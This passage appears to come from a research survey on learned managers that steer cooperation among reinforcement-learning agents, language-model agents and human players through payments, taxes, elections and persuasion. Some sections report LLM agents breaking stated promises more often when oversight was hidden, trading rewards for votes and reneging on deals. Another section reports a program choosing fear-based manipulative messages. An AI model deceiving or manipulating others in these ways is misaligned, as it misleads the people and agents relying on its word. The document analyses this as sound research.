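In the Grok and Qwen groups, a manager added little to the cooperation that agents achieved by talking to each other. Talking alone raised Grok's cooperation from 16% to 95%, and adding a manager that could punish agents raised it to 100%. The paper's most striking claim, that Grok's cooperation rose from 16% to 100% with a manager, therefore includes the effect of talking. Qwen's cooperation was 62% with talking alone and between 56% and 76% with a manager, depending on how the group chose one.

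The first two columns describe the same conditions, yet Gemini's rate differs between them by about 40 percentage points and DeepSeek's by 33. Seyedin and colleagues ran at most five trials per setting and report no measure of variation, so many of the smaller differences could be noise.

The mixed groups are better evidence for the manager. Each contained five of the six models, and all the agents could talk. Cooperation was 99% to 100% in every mix with an elected manager. Without a manager, it was between 80.5% and 90% in the five mixes that included Qwen, and 99.5% in the mix that left Qwen out. When Qwen and Grok were together without a manager, both had almost stopped contributing by the last round. However, the groups with elected managers also had campaign speeches, and the groups without a manager had only two trials each.

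It is less clear that payments were responsible. In another experiment, one model managed four workers running on a different model. Qwen workers cooperated 91% to 95% of the time under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o, well above their rate under a Qwen manager. But the managers' reported spending on punishments and rewards was zero in every pairing. The workers may have responded to a threat that the manager never had to carry out, like the unpaid promises in Monderer and Tennenholtz's scheme, or they may have followed the manager's messages and contributions.

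The zeros may be wrong. If all five agents contribute everything for 20 rounds, the group ends up with 1,200 tokens more than it was given. The reported gain for Claude managing Grok is 1,520. Rewards could explain the extra 320, since each token the manager spends on them gives a worker three.

Giving agents the power to punish each other doesn't help if they use it badly. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a four-player public goods game in which agents had this power. It did not increase cooperation at any model size, and the mid-sized models tended to punish the agents that had contributed most.

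### Salaries, secrecy and elections

Paying the manager a salary of 5 tokens a round gave agents a reason to want the job. Private messages offering deals, such as a reward in exchange for a vote, became more common in five of the six models:

| Model | Deal offers per 100 agent-rounds, no salary | With salary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
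| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

A manager that must win votes can spend the reward budget on its supporters instead of on contributors, which is a new way for an incentive scheme to fail. But of the deals that the researchers could trace to the end, voters broke 39%, managers broke 33%, and both sides kept only 18%.

Seyedin and colleagues measured deception by comparing what agents said they would contribute with what they gave. When everyone could see the manager's punishments, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never broke a promise by more than the allowed margin. When even the punished agent couldn't see who had punished it, their deception rates rose to 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3%. Qwen's stayed at about 21%. Five trials give at most 500 messages per condition, so a 2% rate is at most ten messages.

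Elections took place every five rounds. Single-model groups never replaced their manager in 27 elections. Mixed groups did so in 4 of 48 (8.3%), and each time the job passed between Grok and Claude. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the low turnover to challengers dividing the opposing votes, which let the incumbent win without a majority. This can't be the whole explanation, because if all five agents had voted for themselves, the random tie-break would have removed the manager four times out of five. The incumbents must usually have received votes from other agents.

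Keeping the same manager isn't necessarily a failure either, because in a group of identical models, an election can only replace the manager with another copy of the same model.

### Roles that outweigh payoffs

Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, tested whether language models follow stated payoffs at all, using games without a manager. Four agents, labelled industrialist, government, activist and citizen, each choose once between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly. The experiment varied whether the agents received a description of their role's motives, and whether they saw a table of payoffs for all 16 combinations of actions or had to infer the payoffs from a story.

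In 41 of the 53 scenarios, the environmentally friendly outcome was a Nash equilibrium and the polluting one was not. In the other 12, the reverse was true. The researchers ran each scenario five times in each condition with four small open models: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

In the 12 polluting scenarios, agents with role descriptions almost never reached an equilibrium, even when they could see the payoffs. Removing the descriptions made no difference when the payoffs were hidden. With no role descriptions and visible payoffs, the smaller Qwen model reached an equilibrium in 65% of runs and the larger one in 90%, while Llama and Mistral never did.

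Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that roles suppress behaviour that follows payoffs. This is probably right, but their other scenarios make it doubtful that the Qwen models followed payoffs closely even without roles. In the environmentally friendly scenarios, showing the payoffs to agents without role descriptions cut the larger Qwen model's equilibrium rate from 96.1% to 16.6%. An agent that chose its best response would have done well in both kinds of scenario. The payoff table may have prompted the model to choose selfish-sounding actions, whether or not those actions had higher payoffs.

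A manager can therefore offer a payment large enough to change a rational agent's choice and still not change a language-model agent's choice. The wording of the role descriptions also affects the outcome. With the same payoffs, seven versions led to an average of more than two different outcomes per scenario. These results come from one-round games with small models, so they don't show how a stronger model would respond to repeated payments.

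### A planner that sets taxes

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model set income taxes for 100 simulated workers, as the reinforcement-learning manager does in the AI Economist. The tax planner and the workers all ran on Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights stayed fixed.

The workers control only their weekly hours, from 0 to 100, and earn their skill level multiplied by those hours. The planner controls only the tax rates. At the start of each tax year, it can move the rate in each bracket by up to 20 percentage points, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner tries to maximise

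$$\sum_i \frac{u_i}{z_i},$$

where $u_i$ is a worker's utility and $z_i$ its income before tax, so a gain to a poor worker counts for more.

The agents learn from information in their prompts. The planner's prompt includes past welfare scores and the best tax rates so far, along with instructions to explore at first and later settle on what worked. The workers get more direct help. One example prompt states that reducing hours lowered the worker's utility, and that it should therefore work more than 10 hours. Because the program has already determined whether the worker should raise or lower its hours, the experiment provides little evidence on whether the model could have learned this from rewards alone.

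The planner did better when the workers had more time to adjust. It reached 62.3% of the best welfare with tax years of 8 steps, 84.9% with 64 steps and 90% with 128. Longer years made no further difference. Without the instruction to settle on good rates, welfare with 64-step years fell from 84.9% to 63% of the best.

In the main test, the planner's taxes produced 93% more welfare than the US schedule, and a grid search that started from the planner's solution produced 114% more. In a simpler economy with three tax brackets, rates from Saez's formula also beat the planner's. The paper's abstract claims an improvement over Saez, but these results show the opposite.

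The 93% also depends on the workers' written biographies. A language model judges from each biography whether such a person would be satisfied with the tax, and a dissatisfied worker loses about half its utility. Some of the planner's gain therefore came from finding taxes that suited the biographies, not from changes in work or income.

Karten and colleagues also let the workers vote on who should be planner. In a run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, unlike the managers in Seyedin and colleagues' elections. Karten's voters chose between the incumbent and a challenger, so the opposition vote could not split. In a three-worker economy, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

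### Managing by statements

In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) propose a manager for two players, a separate language model that acts as mechanism designer. It reads both players' prompts, including their private information, and can add a statement to both prompts, add one to a single player's prompt, or change how many rounds of messages the players exchange. It cannot change the players' payoffs; the researchers leave that for later work.

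The experiments measured which pair of actions the players chose. In Chicken, the target was for one player to swerve and the other to stay. The players often failed to reach it even after several rounds of conversation. After further training for both the players and the designer, the players reached it every time, but an untrained designer did not achieve this.

Chicken is a favourable test for this kind of manager. Each target outcome is already an equilibrium, so the players only have to agree on who swerves, and a clear statement can settle that without any payment. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player that cares only about its own payoff still has no reason to cooperate after hearing a statement. The researchers did get cooperation in that game when they prompted one player to seek an efficient outcome and the other to seek a Nash equilibrium. By cooperating, the second player acted against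 the goal in its prompt, so the designer's statements seem to have changed what it was trying to do.

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) describes similar control, in which an outer "researcher" decides what information, feedback and tools to give a language model that writes the agents' policies. The paper calls this closer to information design, the study of what to reveal to whom, than to rewarding behaviour.

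### Paying and persuading

A payment changes what an agent gets for an action, while persuasion changes what the agent believes or wants without changing its payoffs. The two are easy to separate with reinforcement learners, because a payment is a number in the update rule. A prompted language model receives both as text, so the two are harder to separate. For example, a sentence offering 3 tokens for contributing changes the payoff, but it also reveals what the manager approves of.

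*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested five interventions (messages, contracts, payments, penalties and a mediator) on six models in 1,535 games. Without any intervention, the models chose the outcome with the highest total payoff 62% of the time. All five raised that rate, by amounts ranging from 3 percentage points for contracts to 31 for the mediator. This shows that describing a mechanism can improve choices. To show that the payment itself matters, an experiment would have to keep the wording fixed and vary the amount. In the public goods game, for example, a model that follows payoffs should start contributing once the reward per token passes 0.68.

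Persuasion can also do harm that a manager's budget doesn't record. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) had a language model propose messages meant to increase cooperation in a network of 80 simulated agents. Every ten steps, a program chose one message policy. One version selected only for the largest increase in cooperation. Another rejected messages that used fear, misleading claims or too much intensity, favoured gentler ones among the rest, and weakened their effect.

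| Selection rule | Cooperation | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest increase in cooperation | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| Rejects forbidden messages only | 0.802 | 0.960 |
| Rejects them, prefers gentler messages and weakens them | 0.770 | 0.985 |

Unrestricted persuasion therefore gained about 10 percentage points of cooperation over the most restricted version, at a cost of about 12 points of autonomy. But the agents being persuaded were equations, not language models. Each cooperated with probability

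$$\sigma(-0.25 + 2.1\,p + 0.85\,e\,s),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $p$ is the agent's willingness to cooperate, $e$ is its accumulated exposure to messages and $s$ is its susceptibility. Autonomy was 1 minus 0.18 times the average of $e \times s$. The same exposure that raises cooperation lowers autonomy by definition, so the experiment can't show that persuasion harms autonomy. By this measure, an honest message costs as much autonomy as a frightening one that produces the same exposure.

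The unrestricted program, whose only goal was cooperation, chose a fear-based message in all ten rounds. The researchers had added such manipulative options to the list as a test. The language model's own proposals were factual moral appeals.

A manager with a budget could have the same incentive. If its score subtracts payments but does not penalize misleading an agent, a learning manager would tend to replace payments with persuasion. Payment can involve pressure too, since Seyedin and colleagues' manager could take 30 tokens from a worker that started the round with 20. But an agent that knows the terms can at least compare them with its alternatives.

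### Managers and agents that learn

The clearest case of a manager learning what to pay is Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*. A principal offers an agent a share $\alpha$ of the value of its answers. The agent secretly decides which of two language models to use and how many tokens of text to let it generate. If the agent uses a model with maximum accuracy $M$, the quality of its answers under its best choice of tokens is

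$$q = M\left(1 - \frac{\tau}{\alpha}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the smallest share at which using that model is worthwhile. The principal keeps $(1-\alpha)q$, which is highest at $\alpha = \sqrt{\tau}$. With $M = 80$ and $\tau = 0.04$, the best share is 20%, and the principal keeps 51.2. It would keep only 43.2 if it offered 10% or 40%. With two models to choose from, the principal may have to offer more to make the agent switch to the better one.

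Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to six pairs of open models on mathematics and general knowledge questions. The principal and the agent both learned by bandit algorithms, which try options repeatedly and come to favour those with the highest rewards. They settled close to the predicted shares and choices. Payment worked here because it went to a learning algorithm within the agent. The language models only answered questions, and their weights never changed.

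*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) trains the manager by reinforcement learning. It first fits a model of how the agent responds to incentive signals, using recorded or rule-based responses, and then trains the manager against that model with PPO-style updates. The model resembles the surrogates that Yang and colleagues proposed and has the same weakness, which is that the real agent may respond differently from the model.

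Huh and Mohapatra update the weights of both their players and their designer, but they reward the players for correct answers about the game and for choosing the target action, among other things. Those players aren't learning to maximise their own payoffs under a manager's incentives. None of these studies trains language-model agents in the setting of Escape Room and the supply chain, where agents learn from the payments of a manager that is learning at the same time.

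Such training might make agents respond to payments more consistently than the prompted models did, but it might also remove the cooperation that Claude and GPT-4o showed without a manager. *CoopEval* (2026) notes that independent learning in one-shot dilemmas tends to end in defection. A manager would then have to pay for behaviour that it now gets without payment. Agents that can read the whole history of offers might learn to exploit the ratchet effect within a single conversation.

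## How incentive schemes are tested

Groups of agents can do well for reasons that have little to do with a manager's payments. For example, language-model agents cooperated once they could talk to each other. Researchers need several measurements to show that the payments work, as the five-agent Escape Room illustrates. Suppose each agent moves once, and the manager pays 1.1 to each of the two agents that pull the lever while the other three leave.

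| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Raw welfare | 28 |
| Payments | 2.2 |
| Distribution | 10 for each agent that leaves, 0.1 for each that pulls |
| Most an agent could gain by deviating | 0 |
| The same gain once payments stop | 1 for each agent that pulls |

Raw welfare shows whether behaviour improved, and the payments show what the improvement cost. Unlike the total, the distribution shows who benefited.

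The last two rows are about whether the behaviour will last. Researchers can estimate an agent's gain from deviating by retraining it while keeping the manager and the other agents fixed. The estimate may be too low, because the retrained agent may miss its best policy. Researchers can also train all the agents for much longer, which would reveal a delayed collapse like the one in Yang and colleagues' taxed economy. Or they can switch the payments off, as Baumann and colleagues did.

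### What to compare a manager with

A run without a manager shows whether adding one helps. Researchers can also test whether the manager needs to learn by comparing it with a fixed subsidy, such as 1.1 for every pull from the first episode to the last. If the subsidy does equally well, the only benefit of learning was that nobody had to work out the right amount beforehand.

A manager may also do well because it spends a lot. Researchers can control for this by comparing it with a scheme that has the same budget but pays out a constant share of welfare. Any remaining difference comes from when the manager pays and whom it pays. Ivanov and colleagues made this comparison in the Coin Game.

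Simultaneous training is the right comparison for a new training method. If the managers trained by the two methods have the same agents, powers and objective, and the researchers put equal effort into tuning both, a difference in results reflects the method.

Fully cooperative agents, which all maximise the group's total raw reward, give a ceiling. If they reach $W_{\text{coop}}$ and self-interested agents without a manager reach $W_{\text{none}}$, a manager that brings raw welfare to $W$ has closed this share of the gap:

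$$\frac{W - W_{\text{none}}}{W_{\text{coop}} - W_{\text{none}}}.$$

In the five-agent Escape Room, the maximum welfare is 28 and agents that all stay put get 0, so a raw welfare of 14 is halfway between the two. In larger games, the maximum is only an estimate based on how well cooperative agents do, because they can learn badly too.

### Which agents to test on

Most researchers test a manager on the same agents it trained with. If those agents do better than agents without a manager, the manager had some effect. But the agents may still be behaving as they learned to under payments they no longer receive, as the supply-chain factories may have done, and the manager may have adapted to the quirks of that one group.

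Training new agents from scratch under the finished manager removes this shared history. This test is harder because the manager must handle beginners again after a long time with experienced agents. Ivanov and colleagues used it and found that their payments on the small Coin Game grid were too low.

New agents usually have the same learning algorithm and settings as the old ones, so the payments could still work only on agents that learn that way. Ruling this out requires tests on other kinds of agents, such as people or agents with a different algorithm or different goals. Even then, success shows only that the payments work on the kinds tested.

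### Judging a manager over a whole learning run

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, built the test with new agents into the training itself. They call the manager a mechanism and the agents participants. Training repeats four steps:

1. Create participants with random policies.
2. Let them learn by gradient ascent on their own rewards, while the manager's policy stays fixed.
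3. Add up the manager's score over the whole learning run, from the first clumsy attempts to the last.
4. Adjust the manager once to raise this sum, discard the participants and start again.

If $\theta_k$ are the participants' policies after $k$ updates, the manager maximises

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} R^M(\eta, \theta_k).$$

MetaGrad, by contrast, accounts for only one update ahead. Accounting for more updates takes a lot of computation. With $K = 50$ updates per adjustment to the manager and 10,000 adjustments, the participants make half a million updates.

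Balaguer and colleagues calculated the adjustment in two ways. One differentiates through the participants' entire learning run, which requires access to their internals. The other, an evolutionary strategy, tries 256 randomly altered copies of the manager and uses only their scores to move the manager towards the copies that did well.

The first tests used 12 repeated two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The manager is one of the players and is trained to get a high return for itself. It can't pay the other player, so it can influence that player only through its own moves. The alternatives it was compared with included always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Averaged over five runs, the trained manager matched the best alternative in 11 games and clearly beat it in the prisoner's dilemma, with both ways of calculating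 the adjustment. The score doesn't show whether the other player also gained, so the manager may have won by exploiting that player.

A second game is closer to the incentive problems in this report. Each of four participants has an endowment $e_i$ and puts a fraction $\rho_i$ of it into a pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and the manager decides how to divide it. The manager's score is the participants' average return. Over 50 runs, the trained manager beat four fixed rules, which divided the pool equally, at random, in proportion to the contributions $\rho_i e_i$, or in proportion to the fractions $\rho_i$.

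A manager can beat the rule of dividing the pool in proportion to contributions by getting participants to move toward full contribution faster. Under the proportional rule, a participant gets back 1.6 for every unit it puts in, so contributing everything is best for both the participant and the group. But participants learn to do this slowly. A participant that contributes a fraction $\rho_i$ of its endowment $e_i$ has a return of $e_i(1 + 0.6\rho_i)$, so with the study's learning rate of 0.1, each update raises $\rho_i$ by only $0.06e_i$. Over the ten updates in a run, a participant with an endowment of 1 raises its contribution by 60 percentage points, and one with an endowment of 0.3 raises it by 18.

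*Deep mechanism design* describes a learned manager for human players who all had the same endowment. It paid generous contributors more than their proportional share, presumably to teach them sooner that contributing is profitable. A test that measured only final behaviour would miss the advantage of learning this sooner.

Balaguer and colleagues also tested the manager on 236 groups of four people recruited online, and it again did better than the fixed rules. Dropouts weaken this evidence, because a program made random contributions in place of anyone who left. These made up 39% of all contributions, equivalent to about 1.6 of the four players in each group on average. The researchers removed the random contributions from the analysis, but the remaining players had already seen and responded to them.

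### Adapting to learners the manager has never met

The artificial participants in *The Good Shepherd* were new to the manager but used a learning rule it had encountered in training. *MERMAIDE* (Banerjee, Phade and colleagues, 2023) tested the manager on agents that learned differently from those in training, and allowed it at most one practice episode with each new agent.

The first test is a simple game in which an agent gets $u$ for cooperating and $1 - u$ for defecting. If the manager intervenes, cooperating is worth 1 more and defecting 1 less. The manager gets 1 when the agent cooperates, and each intervention costs it 0.75. When the agent can't see interventions in advance and learns only from average payoffs, the manager can secure cooperation by intervening in only some rounds. The payoffs imply that the necessary share of rounds is $(1 - 2u)/2$, or 20% when $u = 0.3$. (The paper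 prints $(2u + 1)/2$, which increases with $u$ even though an agent with a higher $u$ needs less intervention.) The manager then nets 0.85 per round, compared with 0.25 if it intervenes every time.

In the main experiments, the agent uses a bandit algorithm to choose among ten actions. The manager wants one particular action, usually not the agent's favourite. At each of 200 steps it picks a strength $x$ of 0, 0.5 or 1, which adds $x$ to the reward for that action and subtracts $x$ from all the others. Its score is

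$$\sum_{t=1}^{200} \bigl(\mathbb{1}(a_t = a^*) - \alpha x_t\bigr),$$

where $a^*$ is the action it wants and $\alpha$ sets the cost of intervening. The average rewards all lie between 0 and 1, so a strength of 0.5 is always enough to make $a^*$ the best action at that step. The difficulty is knowing when to intervene, since the manager sees the agent's choices but not its rewards or its learning rule.

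The manager has two parts:

- A recurrent network predicts the agent's next action from its past actions and the manager's past interventions.
- A second network uses this prediction to choose the next intervention. Banerjee and colleagues train it by meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that work well on a new agent after a small amount of further training.

The manager trained on 15 agents and was tested on 10 others with different rewards. Some agents used the upper confidence bound rule (UCB), which favours actions the agent has rarely tried, so they explored mostly at the start. Others were ε-greedy: they chose an action at random a fixed share ε of the time. The table gives the average score over three runs, after one practice episode. In each pair of columns, the manager had trained on the less exploratory type of agent.

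| Manager | UCB, same exploration | UCB, much more exploration | ε-greedy, same (10% random) | ε-greedy, 50% random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 3 | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 119 | 77 | 115 | 22 |
| Meta-learning only | 133 | 77 | 122 | 12 |
| Prediction only | 123 | 75 | 115 | 38 |
| Both | 154 | 87 | 138 | 37 |

The full method did best with familiar levels of exploration, even without the practice episode, when it scored 148 and 133 in the first and third columns. With very random agents, it did no better than prediction alone.

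Some of that drop was unavoidable. An agent that acts at random half the time chooses $a^*$ in at most 55% of steps, so no manager could score more than 110, compared with 182 when 10% of actions are random. But the full method's score fell from 76% of the maximum to 34%, so the unfamiliar behaviour also made the manager less effective.

Adapting to a different learning rule was harder still. A manager trained with the full method on UCB agents, then tested on ε-greedy agents without further training, scored 103 when 10% of the agents' actions were random and 67 when 20% were. A manager using prediction alone scored 91 and 62. At higher levels of randomness, the full method lost its advantage. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that meta-learning guarantees adaptation only to agents from the same range as those in training.

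These tests provide good evidence that a manager can adapt quickly to an unfamiliar agent. However, the manager faces only one agent at a time, so there is no conflict between agents, and the agent's actions don't change the state of the environment. The score counts how often the agent does what the manager wants, whether or not that is good for anyone else.

### Human players and the vote

When the learners are people, researchers can't look up their learning rule, reset them or train them for a million episodes. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a manager on imitations of people and then asked real people to vote on it.

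The game again uses a shared pool, in which contributions are multiplied by 1.6. One player gets 10 coins per round, and the other three all get the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins. The manager is compared with three fixed rules, including one that divides the pool equally, so a contributor gets back only 0.4 of each coin, and one that returns 1.6 for each coin to whoever contributed it.

The third rule divides the pool according to what share of their endowment each player gives. If the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2 and everyone contributes everything, the pool grows to 25.6 and each player receives 6.4. Each poorer player gains 4.4 and the richest loses 3.6, which may explain why the richest player's contributions stayed flat under this rule while the others' rose.

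The researchers built the manager in three stages:

1. They trained neural networks on earlier games to predict how much a person would contribute next.
2. They modelled voting on the finding that people tended to prefer the rule that paid them more relative to their endowment.
3. They used reinforcement learning to find the payment rule that won the most votes from these simulated players.

New groups of four then played ten rounds under the manager and ten under a rival rule, in varying order, and voted on which to use in a final paid round. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the vote, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less. Three main experiments involved 4,776 people.

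| Rival | Vote for the manager |
| --- | --- |
| Equal division | 66.2% |
| Return in proportion to contribution | 60.8% |
| Return in proportion to share of endowment given | 54.5% |
| Manager trained on reward-maximising agents | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The last result comes from a further experiment, in which 61 people practised dividing the pool for about an hour, earning £2 for each vote they won. A group of 244 new players then judged them against the manager. The manager's closest contest was with the third fixed rule, where it got 47.4% of the vote when endowments were most unequal, which is not reliably different from a tie.

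The fourth row matters most for judging simulated tests. The two managers differed only in that one was trained with imitations of people and the other with agents that learned to maximise their own return. When endowments were unequal, the manager trained with reward-maximising agents gave most of the pool to the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less. When endowments were equal, the two managers were about equally popular. A manager that succeeds with reinforcement learners can therefore fail with people, at least when players start with unequal endowments.

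Votes also reflect what each player received, which total welfare doesn't show. But a manager that maximises votes could neglect a minority, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge, and winning the most votes doesn't prove that it produced the most welfare.

### Keeping a common pool alive

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) had the manager maximise the players' total earnings instead of votes. They also extended the game over time, so that bad early decisions would leave less to share later. The full dataset covers 4,952 people in groups of four.

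The manager starts with a pool of 200 units and gives some to each player every round. Players keep as much as they like and return the rest, which grows by 40% when it goes back into the pool. The pool can't exceed 200 units, and the game ends if it is empty. If the manager hands out the whole pool each round, players must return about 71% (1/1.4) to keep it full. Together they can then keep about 57 units every round, whereas keeping everything gives them 200 units once.

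The fixed rules hand out the whole pool $R$ every round, according to

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j},$$

where $c_i$ is what player $i$ returned in the previous round. With $w = 1$, everyone gets an equal share, and returning a unit brings a player only 0.35 in the next round as long as the pool is below its limit. With $w = 0$, the same unit brings back 1.4, but a player who once returns nothing gets nothing ever again.

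In the first experiment, 40 groups played under each of four managers for up to 40 rounds. Equal shares usually led to collapse, and only 5% of those games reached the end with all four players still active. Proportional shares kept 60% of games going, but never with all four players active. The learned manager, which was trained on simulated players that imitated people, kept 65% of games going, and all four players were active in more than half of those. Players under the learned manager earned about 150% more in total than under proportional shares, and inequality was about half as large.

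The learned manager shut out players who returned nothing, usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller. The researchers turned this second pattern into a simple rule that divides a fraction $w = (R/200)^{22}$ of the pool equally, where $R$ is the number of units in the pool. The fraction is about 10% at 180 units, about a third at 190, and 100% at 200.

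In a second experiment, players earned as much in total under the simple rule as under the learned manager, and with less inequality. After the researchers retrained the manager on data from 453 more groups, players earned more under it than under the simple rule, but less equally. A hand-written rule can therefore come very close to a learned manager, which is why comparisons with fixed schemes matter. Training the manager was still useful, because the researchers found the rule by studying it.

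Players said they preferred the simple rule and found it fairer and easier to understand. But the comparison favoured that rule, because players were told how it worked, while they were told only that the learned manager aimed to make everyone as much money as possible.

A final experiment tested whether the results were stable by having 80 groups play three games in a row. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the learned manager but fell under proportional shares. So experience didn't help people undermine the manager, at least within a single session. All the players were from the UK or the US, and the researchers warn that the result may not extend to more complicated settings.

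The imitations predicted the human results well, even for the simple rule, which was not in their training data. With enough data, researchers can use such imitations to discard bad managers before anyone plays under them.

### The main studies compared

| Study | Environment | Agents | Compared with | Runs or people | Are payments charged to the manager? | Tested on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
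| Akatsuka and colleagues | Supply chain | 3 | No manager | 10 runs | In full | Training agents |
| Baumann and colleagues | Matrix games | 2, or 10 in one test | No manager, manager removed | 10 runs | At a weight of 0.0002 | Training agents |
| Zheng and colleagues | Taxed economy | 4 or 10 | No tax, US tax, Saez's formula | 10 runs | No, agents get the taxes back | Training agents |
| Yang and colleagues | Escape Room, Cleanup, taxed economy | 2 to 10 | Simultaneous training, US tax | 8, 10 and 4 runs | In full in Escape Room | Training agents |
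| Shu and Tian | Collecting and crafting | 4 or 8 | Fully informed manager, reduced versions | 5 runs | In full after a warm-up | Changing teams |
| Ivanov and colleagues | Coin Game | 2 | Constant share of welfare | – | At a tenth of the weight of welfare | New agents |
| Balaguer and colleagues | Matrix games, shared pool | 1 or 4 | Fixed strategies and rules | 5 and 50 runs, 236 human groups | No, it divides the pool | New agents, people |
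| Banerjee and colleagues | Bandit problem | 1 | No intervention, reduced versions | 3 runs | At a weight of α | Unfamiliar learners |
| Koster and colleagues, 2022 | Shared pool | 4 | Fixed rules, other trained managers, human referees | 4,776 people | No, it divides the pool | People |
| Koster and colleagues, 2025 | Lasting shared pool | 4 | Fixed rules | 4,952 people | Through a smaller pool | People |

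Apart from the 100 workers in Zheng and colleagues' one-step economy, no experiment in the table has more than ten agents. In groups this small, a manager can track each agent separately, and one agent's choice often decides the outcome for everyone.

There are also too few runs to rule out occasional failures. If a manager failed in a quarter of all training runs, the chance of seeing no failures would be 42% with three runs, 32% with four, and about 6% with ten.

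The environments are mostly grid worlds and games with a handful of possible moves. The studies with people have the most convincing samples, but their managers divided money already in a shared pool, so these studies don't show how people would respond to a manager that pays for particular actions out of its own budget, as in Escape Room.

Newer benchmarks for language models could fill part of the gap. Researchers could compare a learned manager with the five fixed interventions in *GT-HarmBench*, where the mediator would be the hardest to beat. But the benchmark measures how prompted models choose, so researchers would also have to train agents under the manager's payments to test whether those payments still work as the agents learn.
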